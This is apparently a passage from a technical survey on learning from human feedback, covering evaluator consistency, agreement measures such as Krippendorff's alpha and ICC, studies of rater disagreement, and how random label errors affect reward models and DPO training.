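To give exact advantages, evaluators would have to see the learner's policy, or "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice they have to estimate the policy by watching. This was easy in the dog experiment, because participants knew in advance how good their dog was and the dog repeated the same route. A learner that tries different actions is harder to judge. If a robot chooses an action 30% of the time in some situation, someone who has seen that situation ten times will typically misjudge the rate by about 14 percentage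 points, even if they remember every instance perfectly. The robot's policy may also have changed by then.

The convergence result doesn't require an accurate estimate of the learner's usual performance. The feedback can be the action's value minus any baseline, as long as the baseline is the same for every action in that state. Suppose the learner in the table now chooses its actions at random, but the evaluator still thinks of it as a bad learner and uses a baseline of 0 instead of 5. Every action then gets 5 extra points. Their effects on the policy cancel out on average, so COACH still learns to prefer the best action, though perhaps more erratically.

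The same argument applies to evaluators who are equally generous to every action. It is weaker when COACH uses an eligibility trace, a fading record of earlier actions that gives them some of the credit. The extra points then also reward the earlier actions that kept the session going, so the learner could again gain by looping.

An evaluator's mistake about one action's consequences doesn't cancel out. An evaluator might praise a robot for fetching a tray because a person would carry it safely, even though this robot drops half the trays it fetches. The praise would make sense if the robot later learned to carry trays, but until then it would lead the robot to break more dishes. The evaluator may also not know what the robot can see. MacGlashan and colleagues left to future research how people picture a learner's policy and how accurate that picture is.

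Comparisons avoid part of this problem because someone who judges two clips side by side holds both to the same standard. When users rate a single chatbot answer, their standard can rise as they get used to a better chatbot, so they may mark down an answer they would have liked a year earlier.

### When people give the other kind of feedback

COACH and TAMER each work best with the kind of feedback they were designed for. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed what happens when an evaluator gives one of three kinds:

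- the action's immediate payoff, without considering what happens later
- 1 if the action is the one the evaluator would have chosen and 0 otherwise
- the action's advantage.

TAMER does badly when the feedback is an action's immediate payoff. Fetching a tray has none, so a robot trained this way would never fetch one. TAMER should do well with right-or-wrong feedback if it tries enough actions. Its performance with advantage feedback is harder to predict. The best action always has the highest advantage, so TAMER would choose correctly if its predictions kept up with the changing feedback. It struggled with advantage feedback in Shah and colleagues' simulations, but they note that it did well with this feedback in other experiments.

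COACH should converge when the feedback is an advantage, but the other two kinds of feedback can lead it to a worse policy because its update doesn't discount later rewards. In one example, going left earns 4 points and then 10 more, while going right earns 10 immediately. If γ is 0.5, going left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10, or 9, so the learner should go right. COACH counts the left path as 14 and goes left. This matters only if the evaluator cares less about later rewards, which may not be true of someone who just wants the dishes done by bedtime.

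Shah and colleagues propose a version called E-COACH that discounts feedback according to how many steps have passed, and they prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. However, their proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that the robot keeps receiving points forever. If the points stop when the robot reaches its goal, looping can again be worth more than going straight there. For example, if γ is 0.95 and the goal is ten correct steps away, going straight there is worth about 8.0 points, while alternating forever between a correct step and a wrong one is worth about 10.3. E-COACH nevertheless performed well with all three kinds of feedback in simulations on a small grid.

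Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats feedback as ordinary reward, did too. Treating feedback as reward can therefore work when the feedback is consistent, but the simulated evaluators didn't give extra praise or lose patience.

Human evaluators use different feedback strategies. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some people praised correct actions and ignored mistakes, others punished mistakes and ignored correct actions, and some gave hardly any feedback. TAMER and COACH learn nothing from silence, even though it suggests a mistake when it comes from the first group and approval when it comes from the second.

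Clear instructions can help the agent interpret silence. In an experiment that the survey describes, Cederborg and colleagues told some people that the agent would take silence as approval and others that it would take silence as disapproval. The instructions changed what people meant by silence, and the agent had to interpret it accordingly to perform well.

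## Measuring how consistent evaluators are

When two people give a robot different feedback, they may mean different things by silence, they may want the robot to do different things, or one of them may have pressed the wrong button. The feedback alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but asking the same person the same question twice helps narrow it down.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

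Self-agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Agreement with others is how often two people give the same answer to a question. Random error lowers both, but a settled difference of opinion lowers only agreement with others.

Suppose evaluators compare pairs of chatbot answers, and each repeats their own choice 80% of the time when shown the same pair again. If their slips are independent, each choice matches the evaluator's settled preference about 89% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. Two evaluators with identical preferences would then also agree 80% of the time, while two with opposite preferences would agree only 20% of the time, when exactly one of them slips. If two evaluators actually agree 65% of the time, they must have opposite preferences on about a quarter of the pairs, since 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% is 65%. Without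 measuring self-agreement, we couldn't rule out that they have identical preferences and slip more often.

High self-agreement doesn't make an evaluator right. One who always prefers the more confident answer is perfectly consistent but may often be wrong. Repeating questions can also overstate consistency if people remember their earlier answers, or understate it if they have changed their minds for good reasons.

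### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of judgements that match. It is easy to understand, but it overstates consistency when evaluators give nearly everything the same label. If two people each mark 90% of answers as safe without reading them, they will agree by chance on about 82% of the answers (81% marked safe by both and 1% marked unsafe by both).

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck. It works with any number of evaluators, and with rating scales as well as categories:

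$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset. On a numerical scale, disagreement can be measured as the squared difference between two ratings. Alpha is 1 if evaluators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

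$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evaluators}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The second term in the denominator measures how much stricter some evaluators are than others. The third covers everything else, including careless mistakes and disagreements about particular answers.

The table compares Ana's ratings of four answers with those of two other evaluators, Ben and Cal.

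| | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| The other evaluator's ratings | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Raw agreement | 0% | 25% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.77 | 0 |

Ben rates every answer one point lower than Ana, so their ratings never match, but they agree completely about which answers are better. Differences between the answers contribute 1.67 to the variance and Ben's strictness contributes 0.5, so the intraclass correlation is 1.67/2.17, or about 0.77. Cal gives every answer a 3 and matches Ana once by chance.

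If Ana and Ben had compared the answers instead of scoring them, they would have made the same choice for all six pairs. People with low agreement on a rating scale may therefore still agree when they compare answers.

Measured agreement also depends on which answers the evaluators rate. If Ana and Ben rated only the two middle answers, their intraclass correlation would fall from 0.77 to 0.5, although Ben would still be exactly one point stricter. A low correlation may mean that the evaluators are unreliable, or just that the answers were about equally good.

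### Looking for repeated questions

Self-agreement is hard to study in existing data because developers rarely show the same output to the same person twice. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two public datasets for cases that came close.

The first dataset comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100, without seeing the number. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of these prompts were deliberately borderline.

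Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. One person in PRISM rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Many of these pairs don't test self-agreement, because the person was rating two different things. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven should get different scores. Those four supply 392 of the 673 pairs of ratings. One of them consists of a story about cruelty to a cat and a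 more graphic version of it.

Their figure for the median PRISM evaluator has a similar problem. They report that this evaluator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall. An appendix gives 54.9% for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. That pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt. PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, and it isn't inconsistent to give a good answer 80 and a bad one 40.

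Even the 44 exact repeats may not all come from separate occasions. After the opening prompt, participants saw two answers at a time from the same model, and for a simple greeting the two could easily be identical. A participant might then move one slider and ignore the other. Several of the published examples include a rating of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

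### When the wording changes the answer

The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent are a better test. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and differed by more than 30 points in 17%.

Two of the pairs had similar rates of large differences but different kinds of error. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, once as a security researcher and once as someone studying security testing. About 22% of people gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. Some people rated the first version more harmful and others the second, so the differences mostly cancelled out.

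The other pair of requests was about how to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. About 24% of people gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart, and one person gave 100 to one version and 0 to the other. Here the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. If the two requests are equivalent, the wording biased the ratings by about 15 points. Ratings of the third pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, were mostly consistent because nearly everyone found both versions harmless.

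Three pairs of prompts are too few to show how common such effects are. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more on equivalent prompts.

### Answers without opinions

Someone who rates the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may have no opinion of it. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a term from public opinion research for an answer that doesn't reflect a real view. They cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. People without an opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of responses.

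In other cases, people form an opinion while they answer, using whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. One PRISM participant gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They may have seen the answer first as balanced and then as evasive, both of which are reasonable. Older experiments found that describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads people to different choices, and that people sometimes choose one option over another but score the rejected option higher.

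PRISM offers some indirect support for this account. Before the conversations, participants rated how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. After a conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered in their choice of answer. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, although Kirk and colleagues note that the design of the task might explain this.

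Whether an evaluator's choice reflects a non-attitude or a constructed preference matters when it becomes a reward. Someone with no opinion should choose each of two answers about half the time, and the resulting reward gap of zero fairly represents their indifference. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on this weak preference can be reasonable. The greater danger is that an irrelevant detail, such as which answer appears first, biases most people the same way.

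Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 exact repeats to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to misreadings or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. One of the apparent misreadings was a rating of 47 for an answer that just repeated the user's question.

The researchers sorted the cases by judging their content. If they couldn't think of a reason why anyone would prefer a higher or lower rating, they generally called the case a non-attitude. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries ended up in that category, but the rule almost guarantees this. A slip of the mouse would look the same as a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness can't be the main cause of the inconsistency because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, but passing a check doesn't mean someone paid attention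 to every greeting.

They called 57% of the inconsistent repeats non-attitudes, not 57% of all ratings. They don't report how many exact repeats received consistent ratings, so their results don't give a rate of self-agreement either.

### Removing inconsistent evaluators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing less consistent evaluators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this result, they used a different measure of consistency, which doesn't involve repeated questions.

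Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. They treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

The ratio can mislead because prompts on the same theme aren't equally harmful. Li and colleagues used a language model to write versions of each request that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. An evaluator who gives 5 to a question about protecting children online and 95 to a request for help deceiving them has judged both well, but the ratio makes this person look less consistent than someone who gives both prompts 95.

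People with low ratios also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency tends to go with permissive judgements. The limits of the scale may explain part of this pattern. Ratings between 0 and 100 can have a standard deviation of up to 50 if they average 50, but only up to 30 if they average 90. Dividing by each person's usual variance only partly corrects for this. A person who rates everything about child harm close to 100 and varies more on other themes will still get a low ratio for child harm.

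To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five evaluators and classified each prompt by majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150, comes close to 18.6%.

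A small change in the panel can flip the verdict on a prompt near the cut-off, and PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts. The experiment doesn't show which verdict was right. The filter also selected stricter people, so it may have changed the panel's standards more than its reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering would improve one.

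More reassuringly, they also found that most people's ratings varied less within a theme than chance would predict. Traits such as age, education and political views explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers can't avoid inconsistent ratings by excluding a particular group.

Developers could measure self-agreement directly by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, for a budget of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 and has each person answer 100 questions twice. If someone's true self-agreement is 80%, the measured rate will typically be within about 4 percentage points of it. With only 20 repeats, around the minimum they recommend, the typical error would be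 about 9 points.

### Three psychiatrists

Non-attitudes should be less of a problem among experts who judge something they care about. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The answers came from four language models, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other answers.

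Agreement was still poor by the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues used, which count any intraclass correlation below 0.40 as poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the answer explained the chatbot's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Across all eight qualities it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.147 overall, far below the 0.67 that Krippendorff recommends as a minimum for drawing conclusions.

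The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study didn't agree well about any of the topics, though they disagreed somewhat more about dangerous situations. On a five-point scale, their ratings differed from the panel's average by 0.602 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Disagreement was therefore slightly higher for hallucinations than for suicide and self-harm, although Jafari and colleagues say it was highest for those two. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only 0.14 of a point.

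Most of the disagreement about boundaries came from a difference in standards. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while psychiatrist A mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. Alpha for this quality was −0.203, and Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative if people use different parts of the scale. If one evaluator gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, their ratings of the same answer would always differ by 2 points, while two ratings drawn at random from all their ratings would differ only about half the time. Alpha would be close to −1, even though neither evaluator's scores varied with the answers.

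Averaging would make the scores more repeatable. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.525. By the same formula, a panel of nine similar psychiatrists would pass 0.75, which counts as excellent, but their average might still reflect a standard that none of them would accept.

### What the psychiatrists had in mind

Interviews after the ratings helped explain the disagreement. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about who is using it.

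These views explain the boundary ratings well. A and C both understood the question, but C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was content if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

The psychiatrists also seem to have had different ideas of what the qualities meant. The correlation between scores for empathy and boundaries was 0.90 for B but only 0.05 for C. B may have seen clear limits as part of treating someone with care, or may have formed an overall impression of each answer and scored everything accordingly.

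Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical outlooks and that more discussion wouldn't resolve it. The interviews make this plausible, but people can find good reasons for their habits after the fact. The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from one person's way of using a scale. The psychiatrists rated each answer once, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same rating again. They all trained in the United States, and psychiatrists elsewhere might differ in other ways.

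Jafari and colleagues see C as consistently strict because C gave the answers low marks for quality and the highest scores for harm. The harm scores support this only if a high score means more harm, but elsewhere they describe 5 as the best score on every scale. In that case, C found the answers less harmful than the other two evaluators did.

### The agreement that developers ask for

Developers of language models don't always report how well their evaluators agree. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers give no agreement statistics in their methods sections. But some developers have used agreement to decide which evaluators to hire.

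*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two projects from 2022. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, the researchers tended to reject candidate evaluators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the candidates were choosing between two equally common labels, 75% raw agreement would be only 0.5 after correcting for chance. Anthropic's researchers let evaluators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't screen evaluators by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking.

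Newer studies show how much agreement depends on the task. Even in their last batch, the three students who labelled Setswana tweets agreed far more than the psychiatrists, who had to decide how a chatbot should treat a person in distress. The students only had to choose a simple label. The psychiatrists' greater expertise evidently didn't make up for the harder question.

### What disagreement means

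Developers who average ratings usually treat disagreement as error. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some evaluators have no opinion to average. Li and colleagues, like Jafari and colleagues, mostly attribute disagreement to real differences in values. All three explanations can apply to the same dataset, and they call for different responses. Averaging helps only with random error, and a "no preference" option could identify evaluators who have no opinion. Neither would settle a dispute between psychiatrists A and C.

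In PluriHarms, evaluators' personal traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that the prompts themselves differ greatly in harmfulness, which limits how much traits can explain. That's true, but a lot of disagreement remains that could come from personal values or noise.

Li and colleagues also found that adapting AI safety models to a person made them better at predicting that person's ratings. This would be impossible if the ratings were random, so people must be consistent in some respects. The models may have learned what each person considers harmful, or just that some people tend to give high numbers. Repeating questions would help here too, because if two people each give stable answers that differ from the other's, carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference.

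Evaluators can disagree consistently because they interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean comforting. Each would pass a test of self-agreement, and they might agree with each other if the instructions were clearer. Coyne suspects that vague instructions explain some of the low agreement in RLHF. An evaluator told that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" has to guess whether to apply the company's policy, the community's standards or their own.

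Which of these an evaluator should apply depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- Evaluators may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider.
- They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks.
- They may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

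If a company wants its chatbot to sound cheerful, the evaluators' job is to apply the company's judgement. An evaluator who prefers a solemn tone has made a mistake, and comparing evaluators' answers with the designers' is a sensible check. The InstructGPT hiring test suits this job, and its researchers said openly that they were training the model on their own preferences.

When evaluators judge a factual question, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, their agreement is useful evidence because independent people are more likely to agree on the truth than on the same mistake, unless they share a bias. But when they judge whether a joke is offensive, the goal is to measure the community's opinion. A 60–40 split may be the correct result, and removing the 40% to improve agreement would make the data less accurate.

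Evaluators with authority don't have to agree either. Coyne suggests giving evaluators this authority over questions such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. A single evaluator doesn't have it. Coyne argues that it requires a random or representative group, and developers who agree to be bound by the group's decisions. Few projects come close to meeting these requirements. PRISM includes samples that roughly match the populations of the UK and the US, but the dataset as a whole skews white, Western and educated.

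Missing opinions are a particular problem when evaluators serve as a representative panel. A few random answers about a medicine's dose weaken the evidence, but adding evaluators can make up for that. If most members of a panel have never thought about a question, their vote may depend on its wording, which would give the person who wrote it more influence than the panel. Giving the panel time to think and asking the question in more than one way would make its decision easier to defend.

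Coyne recommends dividing broad judgements into parts and choosing a role for each part. The psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries could be divided this way. Evaluators should be able to agree almost every time on whether an answer tells users that they are talking to an AI, because that is a fact. Whether every answer should do so is a policy question. The five-point scale for boundaries combined the two questions, so a disagreement about policy looked like an inability to read the answers.

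## What random errors do to learning, and how to correct for them

Suppose an evaluator decides that answer A is better than answer B, then presses the button for B by mistake. If this happens with probability $e$ whatever the evaluator has decided, each recorded choice of A is either a real preference for A or a real preference for B that came out wrong. If evaluators really prefer A with probability $p$, the share of recorded choices that favour A is

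$$(1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

With $p$ at 0.8 and $e$ at 0.2, the recorded share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 68%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 80% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, but 68% corresponds to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. Averaging over more comparisons would make the 68% more precise but wouldn't move it towards 80%, so the estimated reward gap would still be too small.

### How many more comparisons it takes

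Errors also make it harder to tell which of two similar answers is better. Suppose evaluators prefer A 55% of the time, a lead of 5 points over an even split. With a 20% error rate, the lead falls to 3 points. The sampling error of a share near 50% is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons, so a 5-point lead is twice the sampling error after 400 comparisons, while a 3-point lead needs about 1,110, or 2.8 times as many. In general, an error rate of $e$ multiplies the number of comparisons needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$.

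| Error rate | Recorded share if the true share is 80% | Fitted reward gap | Comparisons needed for near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25× |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proposes a version of DPO that corrects for a known error rate, and the same factor appears in its proof. It shows that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. The correction can undo the shrinkage but can't recover the information lost to errors, so at an error rate of 20%, $n$ has to be 2.8 times as large to keep this limit the same as with no errors.

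### When shrunken rewards change the policy

As long as fewer than half of the choices are wrong, a higher true share produces a higher recorded share, and a true majority for A is still recorded as a majority. With enough comparisons, the better answer still gets the higher reward. The shrinkage would be harmless if a policy only had to pick the better of two answers.

But language models are usually trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose A and B start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.5. A reward gap of 1.39 makes A 16 times as likely as B, while a gap of 0.75 makes it 4.5 times as likely. When the policy gives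 one of these two answers, the smaller gap raises its chance of giving the worse one from 6% to 18%.

Lowering β to 0.27 would fix this for one pair but not for all, because large gaps shrink more than small ones. With 20% errors, the recorded share can't exceed 80%, so direct comparisons can't show a gap of more than 1.39, however bad the worse output is.

This can make a policy take too many risks. Suppose a robot can clear a table quickly, slowly, or quickly but with a broken plate. Compared with a quick, clean job, slowness reduces reward by 1 point and a broken plate reduces it by 4.6. If the robot breaks a plate on 30% of its quick attempts, hurrying carries an average penalty of 1.38 points, so it should go slowly. Now suppose evaluators compare each of the two worse outcomes with the quick, clean one, and random errors flip 20% of their answers. The fitted penalties are 0.57 for slowness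 and 1.35 for a broken plate. The average penalty for hurrying then appears to be only 0.41, so the robot hurries, even though the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly.

These examples assume unlimited data. With few comparisons, errors can also reverse the order of two outputs. A large reward model may memorise the wrong choices instead of averaging them out, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026).

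### Adding errors to robot training

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a standard set of tests for learning from imperfect evaluators. Researchers can give the simulated evaluator, a program that judges clips of robots, one weakness at a time:

- It picks the wrong clip 10% of the time.
- It chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it makes more errors on close pairs.
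- It is short-sighted and gives each step of a clip 10% less weight than the next. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten get about 65% of the weight.
- It skips a pair if neither clip earns at least a tenth of what the current policy typically earns in that time.
- It calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than the same threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well when the program gave only correct answers, skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly when it gave wrong answers. For a four-legged robot, skips and ties were even more useful than a perfect evaluator's choices. This may be because a perfect evaluator picks a winner even when the difference is tiny, and the reward model learns to exaggerate that difference.

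*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) ran similar tests with higher error rates. With a perfect evaluator, PEBBLE, one of the algorithms from B-Pref, learned to press a button with a robot arm in 100% of attempts. Its success rate fell to 93% with 10% errors and to 22% with 30% errors, even though it received twice as many comparisons in the 30% test as in the 10% test. Short-sightedness did less damage, lowering PEBBLE's average score on one walking task from 877 to 763 and making almost no difference to the button task.

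Cheng and colleagues' own method, RIME, filters out suspicious comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, agents trained with it pressed the button in 99.9% of attempts at an error rate of 10%, 92.2% at 20% and 38.8% at 30%. At 30% errors, doubling the number of comparisons raised the success rate to 80.0%. For near-ties, going from 10% to 30% errors should require four times as many comparisons, so it makes sense that doubling them recovered only part of the loss.

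They also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students disagreed with an expert-written reward formula in nearly 40% of their choices, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from only 100 comparisons. If those disagreements had been random errors, 100 comparisons would have helped judge near-ties only about as much as four correct ones. More likely, the students mostly disagreed with the formula about clips that were almost equally good, or they had a different but reasonable idea of a good backflip.

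### Adding errors to language-model training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a large reward model on human choices and treated its labels as correct. They then added errors to those labels, at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained a smaller language model on the result with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering users in a chat.

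The trained model's win rate was how often the large reward model preferred its answers to the starting model's. Below an error rate of 30%, each extra 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30. Training still helped at an error rate of 45%, but at 50%, when the choices were random, it made the model worse. The decline should accelerate like this if the information in each choice falls with $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate.

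Random errors did about the same harm at the same overall rate, whether they were spread evenly across pairs, concentrated on close pairs, or made in the underlying scores. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help, and sometimes hurt. The penalty holds back good changes as well as bad ones, and errors have already made the reward gaps smaller.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that flipping 40% of the choices lowered DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded preferences instead of a choice between two answers. When half of the training labels were random, its reward model's average accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Making half of the labels random is milder than reversing half of them, since some random labels are correct by luck. Accuracy on safety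 questions fell less than the average, perhaps because the differences between those answers were clearer.

The number of errors in real datasets is harder to determine. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences conflicted with a reference such as experts' choices, but some of these conflicts may be differences of opinion. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that software flagged 39% of the entries in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, as possible errors. Such software looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so it can also flag close calls and unusual tastes.

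Real errors may also follow patterns that uniform flips don't capture. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates evaluators who make more mistakes when two clips look alike, and finds such errors harder to filter out. For example, two clips of a robot cooking dinner may look almost identical even though in one it leaves the gas on. If evaluators often miss this, the reward model will underestimate how much it matters.

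### Asking several people and taking a vote

The simplest correction is to ask several people to make the same comparison and keep the majority's choice. If one answer is correct and each person errs 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. If each person errs 40% of the time, a majority of five is still wrong 32% of the time. These figures assume that people err independently, and voting can't remove an error that most of them share.

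Voting also assumes that there is a correct answer. If people really prefer A 80% of the time, a majority of three will choose A 90% of the time, and the fitted reward gap rises from 1.39 to 2.15, which overstates the preference. Keeping all three choices in the training data avoids this and preserves more information.

For a fixed budget, it may be better to use each comparison on a different pair than to repeat questions. At an error rate of 20%, comparing three different near-tied pairs once each gives about 1.7 times as much information as taking the majority verdict from three comparisons of one such pair. However, developers need to repeat some questions to estimate the error rate.

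### Adjusting the loss for a known error rate

If developers know the error rate, they can build it into the training penalty. Let $\Delta$ be the predicted reward of the answer that the evaluator chose minus that of the other answer, and let $\sigma(\Delta)$ be the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice. The ordinary penalty is $-\ln \sigma(\Delta)$. The adjusted one is

$$-\ln\left[e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta)\right]$$

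The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded choice after possible errors. In the example, the reward model fits the recorded share of 68% when $\sigma(\Delta)$ for A is 0.8, so it recovers the true gap of 1.39. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to $e = 0.05$ because half of the random answers are right.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent penalty for reward models and another for DPO. The adjusted penalty differs from the ordinary one mainly in how it treats choices that strongly contradict the model. If the model predicts that the chosen answer is 5 points worse than the other, the ordinary penalty pushes the gap towards the evaluator's choice with a force of 0.99 out of a possible 1. With an assumed error rate of 20%,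 the adjusted penalty pushes with a force of only 0.02, because it treats the choice as probably a mistake. This protects the model from evaluators' slips, but a model that is confidently wrong will learn little from the choices that could correct it.

Label smoothing looks similar but has the opposite effect. It trains the model to give the chosen answer a probability of, say, 80% instead of 100%. If the recorded share is already down to 68%, smoothing lowers it further, to 61%, and the reward gap falls from 0.75 to 0.44. Smoothing can make a model less likely to memorise individual mistakes, but Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains, and Cheng and colleagues found that it almost failed.

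Wang and colleagues compared several versions of DPO on two real datasets after flipping some of the choices. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Robust DPO is the method by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. Distributionally robust DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, guards against the worst plausible changes to the data instead of assuming a particular error rate.

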